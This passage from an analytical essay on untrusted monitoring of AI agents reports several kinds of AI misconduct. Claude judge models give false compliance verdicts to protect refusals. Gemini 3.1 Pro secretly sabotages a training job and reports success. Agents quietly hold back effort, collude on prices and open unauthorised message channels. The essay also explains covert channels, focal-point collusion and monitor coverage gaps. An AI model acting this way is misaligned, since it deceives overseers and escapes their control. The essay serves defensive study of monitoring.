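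Opus 4.6 also did most of the automated monitoring of Mythos Preview in everyday use at Anthropic. This arrangement falls between the two columns of the table because the monitor was neither a copy of the model it watched nor unrelated to it. Anthropic read some of the monitors' written reasoning and judged that they reported what they detected.

Anthropic also tried to limit what its models could learn about the monitoring. It removed details of known weaknesses from the public version of its assessment so that future models would not find them through a search or in their training data. When it asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not mention the ones it had removed. Withholding these details applies Drexler's condition about shared knowledge, although the condition gets harder to maintain as models get better at guessing.

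A less reassuring result came from an external partner, which gave models an AI research job whose record already contained small acts of sabotage and asked them to continue it. An early version of Mythos Preview actively carried on with the sabotage at more than double the rate of Opus 4.6. The testers had written the earlier misconduct into the record, and Anthropic noted that the set-up did not correspond directly to the risks it was assessing. Still, a monitor has to read such a record and object to it, and in this test a newer model was more inclined to go along with what it read.

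### Judges that protect what they approve of

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of models withholding an honest report. The researchers gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The instructions involved experiments meant to cause distress in AI models, mass surveillance, or sorting citizens by their politics. The models had to judge whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

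The researchers then varied the sentence that told the judge how developers would use its verdict. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts marked as non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way, so an honest verdict would help train the refusals away. In the reversed version, developers would train against transcripts marked as compliant, so a false verdict would have that effect instead. Another version left the sentence out. The researchers collected 90 verdicts from each model in each version.

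| Judge | Wrong verdicts when honesty would train the refusals away |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

In the reversed version, the rate fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. The judges' written reasoning often confirmed this. In one case, Mythos Preview recognised that the literal answer was non-compliant, objected that this would mean "teaching future models not to behave this way", and gave the opposite verdict.

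Some of the wrong verdicts were probably honest mistakes. With no stated consequence, Mythos Preview got 27.8% wrong, and in the reasoning the researchers inspected from that condition, it usually treated a refusal as obedience to a higher instruction or safety rule. Stating the consequence raised the error rate by nearly 58 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much of the error was deliberate.

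These judges gave false reports without being bribed or asked for help, because they valued what the reports would protect. Sonnet 4.6 was judging transcripts from its own model, yet its error rate was close to those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Shared values seem to have mattered more here than being an exact copy.

Models from other companies did much better, as Drexler's diversity condition would predict. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on this evidence, because they chose behaviour that Claude models tend to regard as morally important and did not search equally hard for causes that might lead the other models to lie.

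The experiment also tested some remedies. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong verdicts to 6.7% and the other Claude judges' rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Several judges then often declined to give a verdict, and Mythos Preview did so about three times in four. Declining is inconvenient but does not mislead anyone. Another remedy kept the looser definition and added an explicit option to decline. Most Claude judges usually took that option, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave a false verdict in 26.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%.

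The effect was at least as strong when models ran an entire simulated audit and wrote a report ending in a verdict. When an honest verdict would have trained the refusal away, Opus 4.6 gave a wrong verdict in all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, the three models made no such errors in 30 audits. In one case, the report by Opus 4.6 accurately described the refusal and then labelled it compliant. A person who read the report would have noticed the problem, but a program that collected only the labels would not have.

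A monitor is useful only if people can rely on its reports when it disagrees with them. The judges are easy to sympathise with, since many people would also want a model to refuse mass surveillance. They were not covering up sabotage either, because the refusing model had been open about what it was doing. But giving a model better values does not guarantee reliable reports, because a model with strong moral views may find more occasions to mislead its overseers for a good cause.

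The same researchers found a model that sabotaged its employer's work for the sake of another model. In a fictional project at an AI company, an agent had to run a training job that it believed would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. The agent had already objected, and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it made the training ineffective, reported that the job had succeeded, and admitted the truth only when the leader asked pointed questions.

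Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of its 20 runs. The other ten never did so in a combined 200 runs, although many of them stopped or changed the job without permission and told the team. Open interference still breaches instructions, but people can respond to it. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that never sabotaged the job could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes that model's high rate less representative. Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not clearly explain the sabotage.

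Lynch and colleagues point out how the two failures could combine. A research agent might secretly spoil a training run it objects to, and the model that reviews the record might not report the sabotage because it shares the objection. The two models would not need to communicate. The experiments tested the two failures separately, mostly in different models, so they do not show how often both would occur in the same company's systems.

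## How instances of a model could coordinate

An AI alone in a box can signal only to its guards. When a company runs thousands of instances of a model, the instances can also coordinate, either by passing messages or by separately reaching the same decision.

Bostrom briefly discussed this in 2014, outside his chapter on control. In a list of advantages digital minds would have over biological ones, he observed that human groups lose a great deal because their members never fully share a purpose. He wrote that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such coordination problems.

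However, identical weights do not guarantee a common goal, because each copy's goal may be to finish its own task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same model were each told to convert one shared program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In another experiment, agents competed for places in a job queue instead of taking turns, as members of a copy clan would have done. They sent 2.4 million requests in a single run, and the system accepted 117.

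### What a message can carry

Computer scientists were studying how programs could leak information decades before language models existed. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and doesn't want it to pass the data to its owner. Even if the program can't save files, it may send its owner a bill whose amount depends on the data. Other programs can also observe its side effects, such as the load it puts on the computer. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for side effects like these, which were never intended for communication. Closing them completely could take a lot of resources, so he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit how much information they carry.

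A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. A bill for any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024 carries at most ten bits. If the customer requires the bill to match one of four fixed prices, it carries at most two bits.

In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1983), Gustavus Simmons describes two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape together. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read them. Simmons showed that the prisoners can still communicate secretly if the sender can choose among several versions of a letter that the warden finds equally acceptable, because the choice itself can convey a message.

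In untrusted monitoring, the developers are like a prison warden, and the worker model and its monitor are like prisoners who exchange letters. The developers cannot simply block this communication, because the monitor's job is to read what the worker writes.

The number of equally acceptable versions of an output limits how much information the choice between them can carry, as it does for an oracle's answers. If a sentence has eight equally acceptable wordings, the choice can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A report of 40 such sentences could carry up to 120 bits, whatever code the instances use.

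A writer who wants to avoid attention has less freedom than this. Say a model normally uses one of the eight wordings 65% of the time and each of the other seven 5% of the time. To keep its habits looking normal, it has to stick to those proportions, and the choice then carries at most

−0.65 log₂ 0.65 − 7 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 1.9 bits.

So developers gain something just by knowing how the model usually writes.

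The two sides can do more with a few bits if they already share an understanding. A page-long plan of about 3,000 bits would take 25 reports of 120 bits each, while a signal to go ahead with something both sides already understand takes one bit. A monitor may not need even that signal, because it can already see the output it is supposed to report. Limiting capacity is therefore much more useful against new plans than against an understanding that both copies acquired in training.

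### Narrowing the channel

One way to lower capacity is to have a trusted model reword each output before another instance reads it. If the rewriter chooses its words without regard to the original wording, that wording conveys no information to the reader. Even a careless rewriter reduces capacity a lot. Suppose it leaves each sentence unchanged 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the eight wordings at random. The original wording then appears with probability 0.1 + 0.9/8, or about 21%, and each of the other seven appears about 11% of the time. If the reader cannot tell which sentences the rewriter left alone, capacity falls from three bits per sentence to about 0.04, which is less than two bits for the whole 40-sentence report.

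Rewording does little damage to a memo, but it is riskier for a computer program, a proof or a contract, where a small change can alter the meaning and a weak rewriter may garble work it does not understand. Rewording is also meant to preserve content, so it does not remove anything a model conveys through its choice of what to say.

Developers can also restrict the format of the monitor's reports, as in Bostrom's yes-or-no oracle. A monitor that may return only a whole number from 0 to 10 sends at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, per report to anyone who later reads it. But a human reviewer can't tell from the number why the monitor chose it. Requiring the monitor to also cite one of 1,000 lines in the worker's log would let the reviewer check an alarm quickly, but it would raise the limit to about 13.4 bits.

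A blunter measure is to isolate instances, giving each its own files and no view of the others' work. If 100 instances can all write to one another, 4,950 pairs could be exchanging information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant most of its agents to be isolated from one another in training and tests, and gave only some of them tools for delegating work.

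Isolating instances from each other reduces performance more on some jobs than on others. Anthropic had 45 instances of Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum, and compared them with instances that each searched an assigned area alone. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The lone instances found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. However, roughly half of the group's finds were in code that the lone instances had not been told to search, and in the core code the two methods were about equally efficient. Isolation probably reduces performance only a little when a job splits into independent parts like this. It should matter more when agents have to build on each other's work, though current models do not always make good use of the chance to do so. When Anthropic had agents build a computer game together, two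 of the newer models avoided conflicts mainly by hardly touching each other's code.

### Agreement without messages

People can sometimes coordinate without contact. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them could not arrange it. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. These choices are called focal points, meaning that they stand out to each person and each expects them to stand out to the other.

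Copies of a model often make the same choice without trying to. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started a project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working version the same name. Two agents chosen at random from the 30 would have matched at least 35% of the time, although they could have picked almost any name. In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", without guidance on the subject. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ.

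Agents can also coordinate by watching what others do. Anthropic set up a market in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Removing all direct channels did not restore competition, because the agents could still read one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

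A focal point is hard to keep secret from people who have access to the same model. Developers can present a thousand fresh instances with the same situation and see what most of them choose. Like other behavioral tests, this only works if the instances respond as they would in a real situation.

Focal points work when both sides want to match. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, was interested in cases where each side would gain by betraying the other. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, he described a game he had played by post with 20 friends. Each player chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all the other players. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

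Hofstadter argued that perfect reasoners in identical positions would realise that they must all reach the same answer. They would therefore cooperate, since each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He called this superrationality, but when he tried the game on his friends, fourteen defected. Copies of a model fit his assumption of identical reasoners better than his friends did, at least when the copies face the same problem.

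Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes another way for players to cooperate, which doesn't require trust, a shared goal or repeated dealings. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before making a choice. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

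This version is fragile, since a difference of one character ends the cooperation. It also fits language models imperfectly, because two instances share their weights but don't normally inspect them, and each one's behavior also depends on its context. Learning only that the other is a copy gives an instance less information than Tennenholtz's programs have.

### Two copies that can report each other

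In this invented game, two copies of a model check each other's work, and each has caught the other doing something forbidden. Each decides whether to report it without communicating with the other. The first number in each cell is copy A's payoff and the second is copy B's.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both instances stay silent, neither is caught. If only one reports, the developers credit it for its honesty and keep it in service, and they retire the other. If both report, the developers restrict both.

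Whatever B does, A gets one more by reporting. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, therefore tells A to report, because A's choice has no effect on B's. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen it. Since B is a copy, A's choice is some evidence of B's. If *c* is the probability that the two choose alike, silence is worth 3*c* on average and reporting is worth *c* + 4(1 − *c*), so silence is better when

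3*c* > 4 − 3*c*, or *c* > 2/3.

Hofstadter's argument is the case where *c* = 1. Whether two copies that are similar enough will report or protect each other therefore depends on which of the two theories they follow, even if the payoffs are the same. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and a trained model may not follow either consistently.

Developers can influence a model by changing the payoffs, to the extent that the model cares about them. If they gave full credit for an honest report even when both copies made one, so that each received 3, silence would never be better than reporting, however similar the copies were.

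A copy clan does not face this dilemma. If each copy values the other's payoff as much as its own, the outcome is worth 6 to each when both stay silent, 4 when one reports and 2 when both do. Each copy then does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so silence is the best choice under both decision theories. The dangerous case Bostrom described therefore requires only that the copies really share a goal, not that they reason in an unusual way.

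The table also depends on both copies facing the same choice, but in untrusted monitoring the worker usually acts first and the monitor then reads the result. The monitor cannot treat its own silence as a sign that the worker will cooperate, because the worker has already acted. To collude on Hofstadter's grounds, the monitor would have to work out which policy would have been best for both copies before either knew its role, and follow it even though reporting would now serve it better. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning, but it demands more of a model than expecting a twin in the same position to do the same thing. The copies' contexts also differ, so they may not reach the same decision even two-thirds of the time.

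Experiments on how models play such games have had mixed results. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game with the same basic dilemma and let them communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their earnings. Their choices were closely correlated, as Hofstadter assumed, but they did not cooperate. Anthropic treats this as a failure of coordination, but the equivalent for two monitors would be that both report, which is what developers want. In the pricing game, however, the agents started colluding almost at once. Neither experiment involved reporting misconduct, so they are only a rough guide to what monitors would do.

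### How plans and attitudes spread

In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on limits to communication between instances. It argued that an instance that had gone wrong would struggle to spread either the cause, such as an unusual piece of text, or a complex plan with steps for different instances. It would have to use code changes, internal messages and other text that automated monitors or employees were likely to see. Anthropic accepted that models might write text that people could not interpret, or find a channel that nobody watched. It considered this risk low because Mythos Preview did not seem to encode its reasoning during training, and because recent models often struggle to produce complex ciphers that monitors could not decode.

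The argument gets stronger as a plan spreads to more instances. If each instance that receives the plan adds an independent 1% chance that somebody notices it, the chance that nobody has noticed after 300 instances is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Anthropic applied the argument only to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair. The argument also covers only what instances must communicate, so it does not help against copies that would act alike without communicating.

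Information can also pass from one session to later ones. Anthropic tested its own methods on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave only after several sessions had used the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the problem, although its monitoring could detect the harmful behaviour itself.

Anthropic disclosed an incident in its August 2026 Risk Report that bears on how quickly people notice such things. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recounts that several Claude agents were working on a safety experiment in which they had to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook, while the researchers followed their progress mainly through automated scores, the data the agents produced, and summaries.

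One agent became concerned that the task amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It recognised that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it recorded the decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

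The agent exerted this influence openly rather than through secret signals, by writing its decision in ordinary language in a file that the researchers could have read at any time. Rewording the notebook would not have helped, because a faithful rewording would have passed on the same doubts. The researchers were looking at the scores instead of the text. If 300 people all watch the same reassuring score, their chances of noticing a problem are not independent, so the 5% figure no longer applies.

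The incident supports the April argument in one respect, because the influence travelled through readable text and a person found it. But the person found it because progress was slow, not because a monitor flagged the text, and some attacks could be over within three days.

The notebook's effect is also uncertain. The agents ran on similar models and had the same task, so some might have developed the same reservations on their own. Researchers could test this by repeating the task without the first agent's note and counting how many agents still held back.

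Anthropic had asked for new ways to make models misaligned. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that the company should want Claude to readily comply with such a request. He suspects a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, more than a failure of alignment. He agrees that quietly holding back effort could become dangerous, and concludes that Claude needs to be free to refuse openly. Anthropic was also concerned that in later cases agents might stop writing their reasons where others can read them.

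The April argument looks weaker in light of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that agents it had meant to isolate had set up an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and that they adopted goals from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Of the 533 agents active while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% quickly joined in. They realised this was unethical and outside their task, but believed it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Their behaviour was closer to that of a copy clan than anything in Anthropic's experiments, although these agents came from more than one model and sometimes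 hindered each other.

Anthropic assumed in its argument that channels would be monitored, but OpenAI had switched off its monitoring of misconduct for these tests. People still had a chance to notice, because an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages during training in late May. However, the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know about the exchange or its significance. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, some of the training that makes agents useful in teams also makes them harder to isolate from one another.

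In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests not reading too much into how readily the agents joined. They were unlikely to discover the exchange unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, he points out, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to mitigate at present, though he thinks this spread may be difficult to simulate realistically.

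Anderson is more worried about failures that strike many instances together. If something in a shared codebase or on a popular website leads one instance astray, it may do the same to every other instance that encounters it, even if none of them has a lasting goal or a plan to coordinate. A monitor that runs on the same model and reads the same material could be affected too. He therefore recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

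## How much checking a limited budget buys

An audit budget is the amount of human attention and computing power available for checking outputs. Bostrom had little reason to discuss one in 2014, because the narrow channel he described let out so little output that people could read all of it.

Working agents, by contrast, produce more than people can practically read. The hypothetical company in the earlier examples would need 1,250 full-time readers, all able to follow expert work, to read all 100,000 of its agents' weekly exchanges at half an hour each. Models can do most of the reading, but they use extra computing power (about 20% at OpenAI), and people still have to review what they flag.

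Anthropic ran short of human reviewers in the spring of 2026. Its automated checks were flagging faults in training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag. Anthropic later said it had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them. A company can slow production to match the amount of checking it can do, but few will want to do so for long.

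### Fifty cases a week

In April 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how it monitored its staff's use of Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, read the records afterwards. One monitor saw only what Mythos Preview had written, including its reasoning, and another also saw the material that Mythos Preview was responding to. Each flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. A second stage filtered out common kinds of false alarm, which removed 95% of the second monitor's flags, and summarized the rest. Researchers read about 50 cases a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the same figure for August.

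Anthropic tested how many real cases the second stage loses by mixing five records of misconduct, which people had produced in an exercise, into a day's traffic. Four of the five surfaced, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If 80 of 100 records had surfaced, the range would have narrowed to about 71% to 87%. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without remeasuring how many real cases they drop.

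Such a filter can discard alarms about real incidents. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both exchanges, and Anthropic would have liked to see them, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to focus on more serious dangers. Anyone designing a filter that discards 95% of alarms has to choose which kinds of trouble to prioritise before knowing what will go wrong.

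Better detection also takes more reading time. Anthropic's second monitor originally answered immediately, while a later version reasoned first. The later version caught 100% of a set of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92%, but it also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the traffic came from different periods, but a developer with no second stage would have had to read about three times as much to catch the last 8%.

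Anthropic widened the monitoring in August, but it still does not cover everything the model does inside the company. In April Anthropic argued that the gaps worked like a fixed reduction in recall, because Mythos Preview did not know where they were. That is reasonable as long as the model doesn't find out. A gap that covers a fifth of the traffic hides a fifth of the misconduct if the model acts at random, but it can hide all of it if the model knows where the gap is.

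### What 52 readings can catch

The invented company's monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a week and catches, on average, 2.7 of the three harmful exchanges. Suppose its triage performs roughly as Anthropic's did, passing on 5% of the false alarms and 80% of the true ones. People then read 50 false alarms and 2.2 true ones, or about 52 cases, which takes 26 hours.

For any one harmful exchange, the chance of reaching a reader is

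*q* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the monitors' errors are unrelated from one exchange to the next, the chance that at least one of the three reaches a reader is

1 − (1 − *q*)³ = 1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%.

If the same people instead read 50 exchanges picked at random, they would have about a 0.15% chance of finding one of the three. To match the monitor, they would have to read 72,000 exchanges a week. Even an imperfect monitor, if it is honest, therefore makes an hour of reading more than a thousand times as productive.

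The 98% is the chance of catching at least one of the three. The company catches all three in only 37% of weeks. A single catch is valuable mainly because people can follow it up. Anthropic expects its staff to reverse the damage, search for similar actions, block the route the model used and change the training. Anthropic has not tested how well such investigations work, and it expects them to be less reliable when the evidence is ambiguous.

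Readers may also dismiss a harmful case that reaches them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissal. At the invented company, 50 of every 52 cases are false alarms, so a tired reader has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If readers recognise 90% of the harmful cases they see, *q* falls to about 0.65 and the chance of catching at least one of three falls to 96%.

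Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's reasoning because the company already detects and tolerates some lesser misconduct. Repeated attempts would expose a dangerous model only if its behaviour looked different from what reviewers are used to seeing. A reviewer who has seen forty agents work around a blocked permission to finish a job may not look more closely at another that does so for worse reasons.

### How many attempts to expect

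Under the formula, the chance of catching the model rises with each attempt it makes. If it makes only one, the chance is just 72%. Anthropic therefore argued in April that Mythos Preview, if it attacked at all, would probably do so several times.

Its reasoning runs as follows. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with the same probability. Instances that cannot communicate have no way to agree that only one of them will act. The model's best hope of attacking exactly once is to attack with probability 1/*n* at each opportunity, and even then the chance of exactly one attack is only

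(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1),

which is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number grows. More often than not, the model attacks either never or at least twice. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to tune its rate so well.

This is correct, but it does not quite establish that a model which attacks once will attack again. With many opportunities and the rate tuned in this way, the model never attacks in 37% of cases. In the other 63%, it attacks exactly once 58% of the time. A model that averaged only one attack in ten such periods would, if it attacked at all, almost always stop at one.

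Anthropic's conclusion survives in a different form, because a model that rarely attacks usually does no harm. With many opportunities and an average of *m* attacks, the chance that the model attacks and every attack escapes notice is about

e^(−*qm*) − e^(−*m*).

When *q* is 0.72, the chance that the model attacks and is never caught is at most about 12%, at any attack rate. The chance peaks when the model makes a little over one attack on average, because at lower rates it usually doesn't attack and at higher rates it is usually caught. A developer might accept a 12% risk of missing minor sabotage, but probably not of missing a catastrophe.

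### Misses that come together

All of this treats each miss as a separate piece of bad luck. A colluding monitor misses everything at once, for the reasons that apply to copies with shared aims. If *s* is the probability that all the monitors stay silent together, the chance of catching at least one of *n* harmful exchanges becomes

(1 − *s*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*),

which can never exceed 1 − *s*.

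| Harmful exchanges | Chance of catching at least one, with unrelated errors | The same, with a 10% chance that all monitors stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90.0% |

Suppose instead that the monitors stayed silent on a random 10% of exchanges, independently each time. They would still catch a single harmful exchange 65% of the time, as in the last column, but they would catch at least one of three 96% of the time and at least one of ten almost always. Two companies could therefore measure the same recall on single cases and face quite different risks, because more attempts raise the chance of detection when misses are random but not when monitors collude.

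Some honest errors don't average out either. In April Anthropic disclosed that a tester from METR had found an approach the company's monitors almost never caught. Suppose a monitor always misses one harmful method in ten and sends 80% of the uses of the other methods to a reader, which again makes *q* 0.72 on average. A worker that uses the same method three times gets caught at least once in 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or 89%, of cases, close to the figure for collusion. A different kind of monitor may well catch the methods the first one misses, so this problem is easier to fix than collusion.

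Collusion also limits how much the company can learn from a clean record. Suppose the company initially puts a 20% chance on its agents attempting three harmful exchanges a week, and a 10% chance on the monitors all hiding it if they were. After one week in which readers find nothing, the company should lower the 20% to about 3%. After ten such weeks the estimate should be 2.4%, and it will still be there after ten years, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the monitors are hiding the exchanges, which more clean weeks cannot resolve.

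A weak check that does not depend on the monitors can do more here than a better monitor. Anthropic relies on several such checks: people and models that review old code, security systems, and employees who know the model's usual mistakes and do not take its claims at face value. Suppose the invented company's staff notice 1% of harmful exchanges during their ordinary work. With 156 harmful exchanges a year, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. This raises the ceiling on detection over the year from 90% to about 98%. Reading 50 exchanges a week at random would raise it by less than one percentage point.

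### What random audits can find

Although random reading looks like a waste of time by these figures, it prevents a disloyal monitor from influencing which cases people see, as in Anthropic's search for collusion.

If people read 300 randomly chosen outputs that the monitor passed as harmless and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate (the share of passed outputs that are harmful) is below about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful outputs only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the time. As a rule of thumb, people who check *n* outputs and find no harmful ones can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/*n*.

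People can learn little about rare events from that. At the invented company, a miss rate of 1% would mean about 990 undetected harmful exchanges a week, while the true number is 0.3. To bring the limit down to the true rate, people would have to read nearly a million exchanges without finding a harmful one, which would take about 380 years at 50 a week.

Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview being dishonest about a forbidden workaround, or trying to make one harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single outputs of the model). That is less than one in 500,000, so a random sample of 300 completions would almost never contain an example. Only a model could have read enough completions to produce this figure, which includes only the cases that model recognised and flagged.

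Random audits work much better on common faults than on rare ones. If the monitor overlooks something that happens in 5% of exchanges, such as agents overstating how well they tested their work, a random sample of 60 exchanges has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Audits may therefore catch an agent's everyday dishonesty, though sabotage may be too rare to find this way.

Readers can also sample where misses are more likely. The invented company's triage discards about 950 alarms a week, and on average 0.54 of them are real, or one in about 1,760. Among the 99,000 exchanges that the first monitor never flagged, one in 330,000 is harmful. An hour spent on the discarded alarms is therefore nearly 190 times as likely to turn up a miss. However, this tests only the triage, and if the first monitor is colluding, the harm is in the exchanges it never flagged.

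OpenAI takes a random sample on a much larger scale. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen still goes to the next reviewer. (Frontier training and employees' use of Codex skip the screen and go straight to that reviewer.) The sample catches little additional harmful activity. If the screen catches 95%, a random 5% of what it misses brings the total to 95.25%. But the sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the screen misses. If the reviewer finds three harmful cases in the sample, roughly 60 passed the screen, and the reviewer never saw about 57 of them.

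The next reviewer is also a model, so this sample can check the screen but can't show whether that reviewer is withholding reports of problems. At some point a person, or a model that developers have better reason to trust, has to read a sample too. Real problems are rare, but testers can plant as many test cases as they like. These cases measure how often a reviewer misses problems by mistake, not whether it would deliberately hide them.

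### Whether audits can deter a model

Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and the threat of an audit keeps many other taxpayers honest. Game theorists study this effect with a model called the inspection game. A worker who breaks a rule gains *g* if nobody checks, and loses *b* if somebody does. If the probability of an audit is *a*, breaking the rule brings (1 − *a*)*g* − *ab* on average. The worker does better by obeying when

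*a* > *g* / (*g* + *b*).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, an audit probability above 10% is enough.

An inspector benefits from being able to commit to an audit rate in advance. Without that commitment, an inspector who believes that everyone is obeying will want to stop auditing, which makes breaking the rule worthwhile again. If the inspector loses 1 from each audit and 100 from each undetected violation, the game settles at an audit rate of 10% and a violation rate of 1%. A heavier penalty would then reduce audits but not violations. An inspector bound to audit slightly more than 10% of the time can reduce violations to zero.

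The invented company would need 10,000 readings a week to audit 10% of all exchanges at random. Its 50 random readings give each exchange a 0.05% chance of being read, which would deter a worker only if the penalty were about 2,000 times the gain. If an honest monitor directs the readers, a harmful exchange has a 72% chance of being read, and a penalty of 0.4 times the gain is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on the monitor almost as much as detection does.

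Deterrence also depends on the worker having something to lose. An embezzler who is caught may lose a job and go to prison, but an instance of a model ends when its task ends, whether or not anyone catches it. The threat of retirement or retraining therefore works only on a model that cares about something beyond its present task.

A model with a secret long-term aim might have a lot to lose from being caught, because developers could retrain it and remove the aim. Suppose fully achieving the aim is worth 1 to the model and staying in service is worth 0.1. An audit probability just over 9% would be enough to deter a small act of sabotage worth 0.01, but deterring a single act that achieved the whole aim would take a probability above about 91%. So audits might deter gradual sabotage and still fail to deter a decisive act.

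Most of the misconduct that companies found in 2026 did not look like scheming. Anthropic judged that when Mythos Preview broke rules, it was typically trying to finish its assigned task. Later retraining does not deter such a model, but losing the task might. In August Anthropic introduced a classifier for its hacking tests that recognises an attempt to escape the test environment, blocks it and ends the task, so the model loses the chance to finish.

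A model can learn from that penalty only if it receives the penalty in training, but there it may learn to hide the misconduct instead, as with Google's accidental penalty for shortcuts. When Anthropic built a similar classifier for training, it modified the design to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the classifier. Developers who want to keep their monitors reliable therefore have to give up much of the deterrent. For models of this kind, audits are useful mainly because they help people find and repair faults.

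### Harm that cannot be undone

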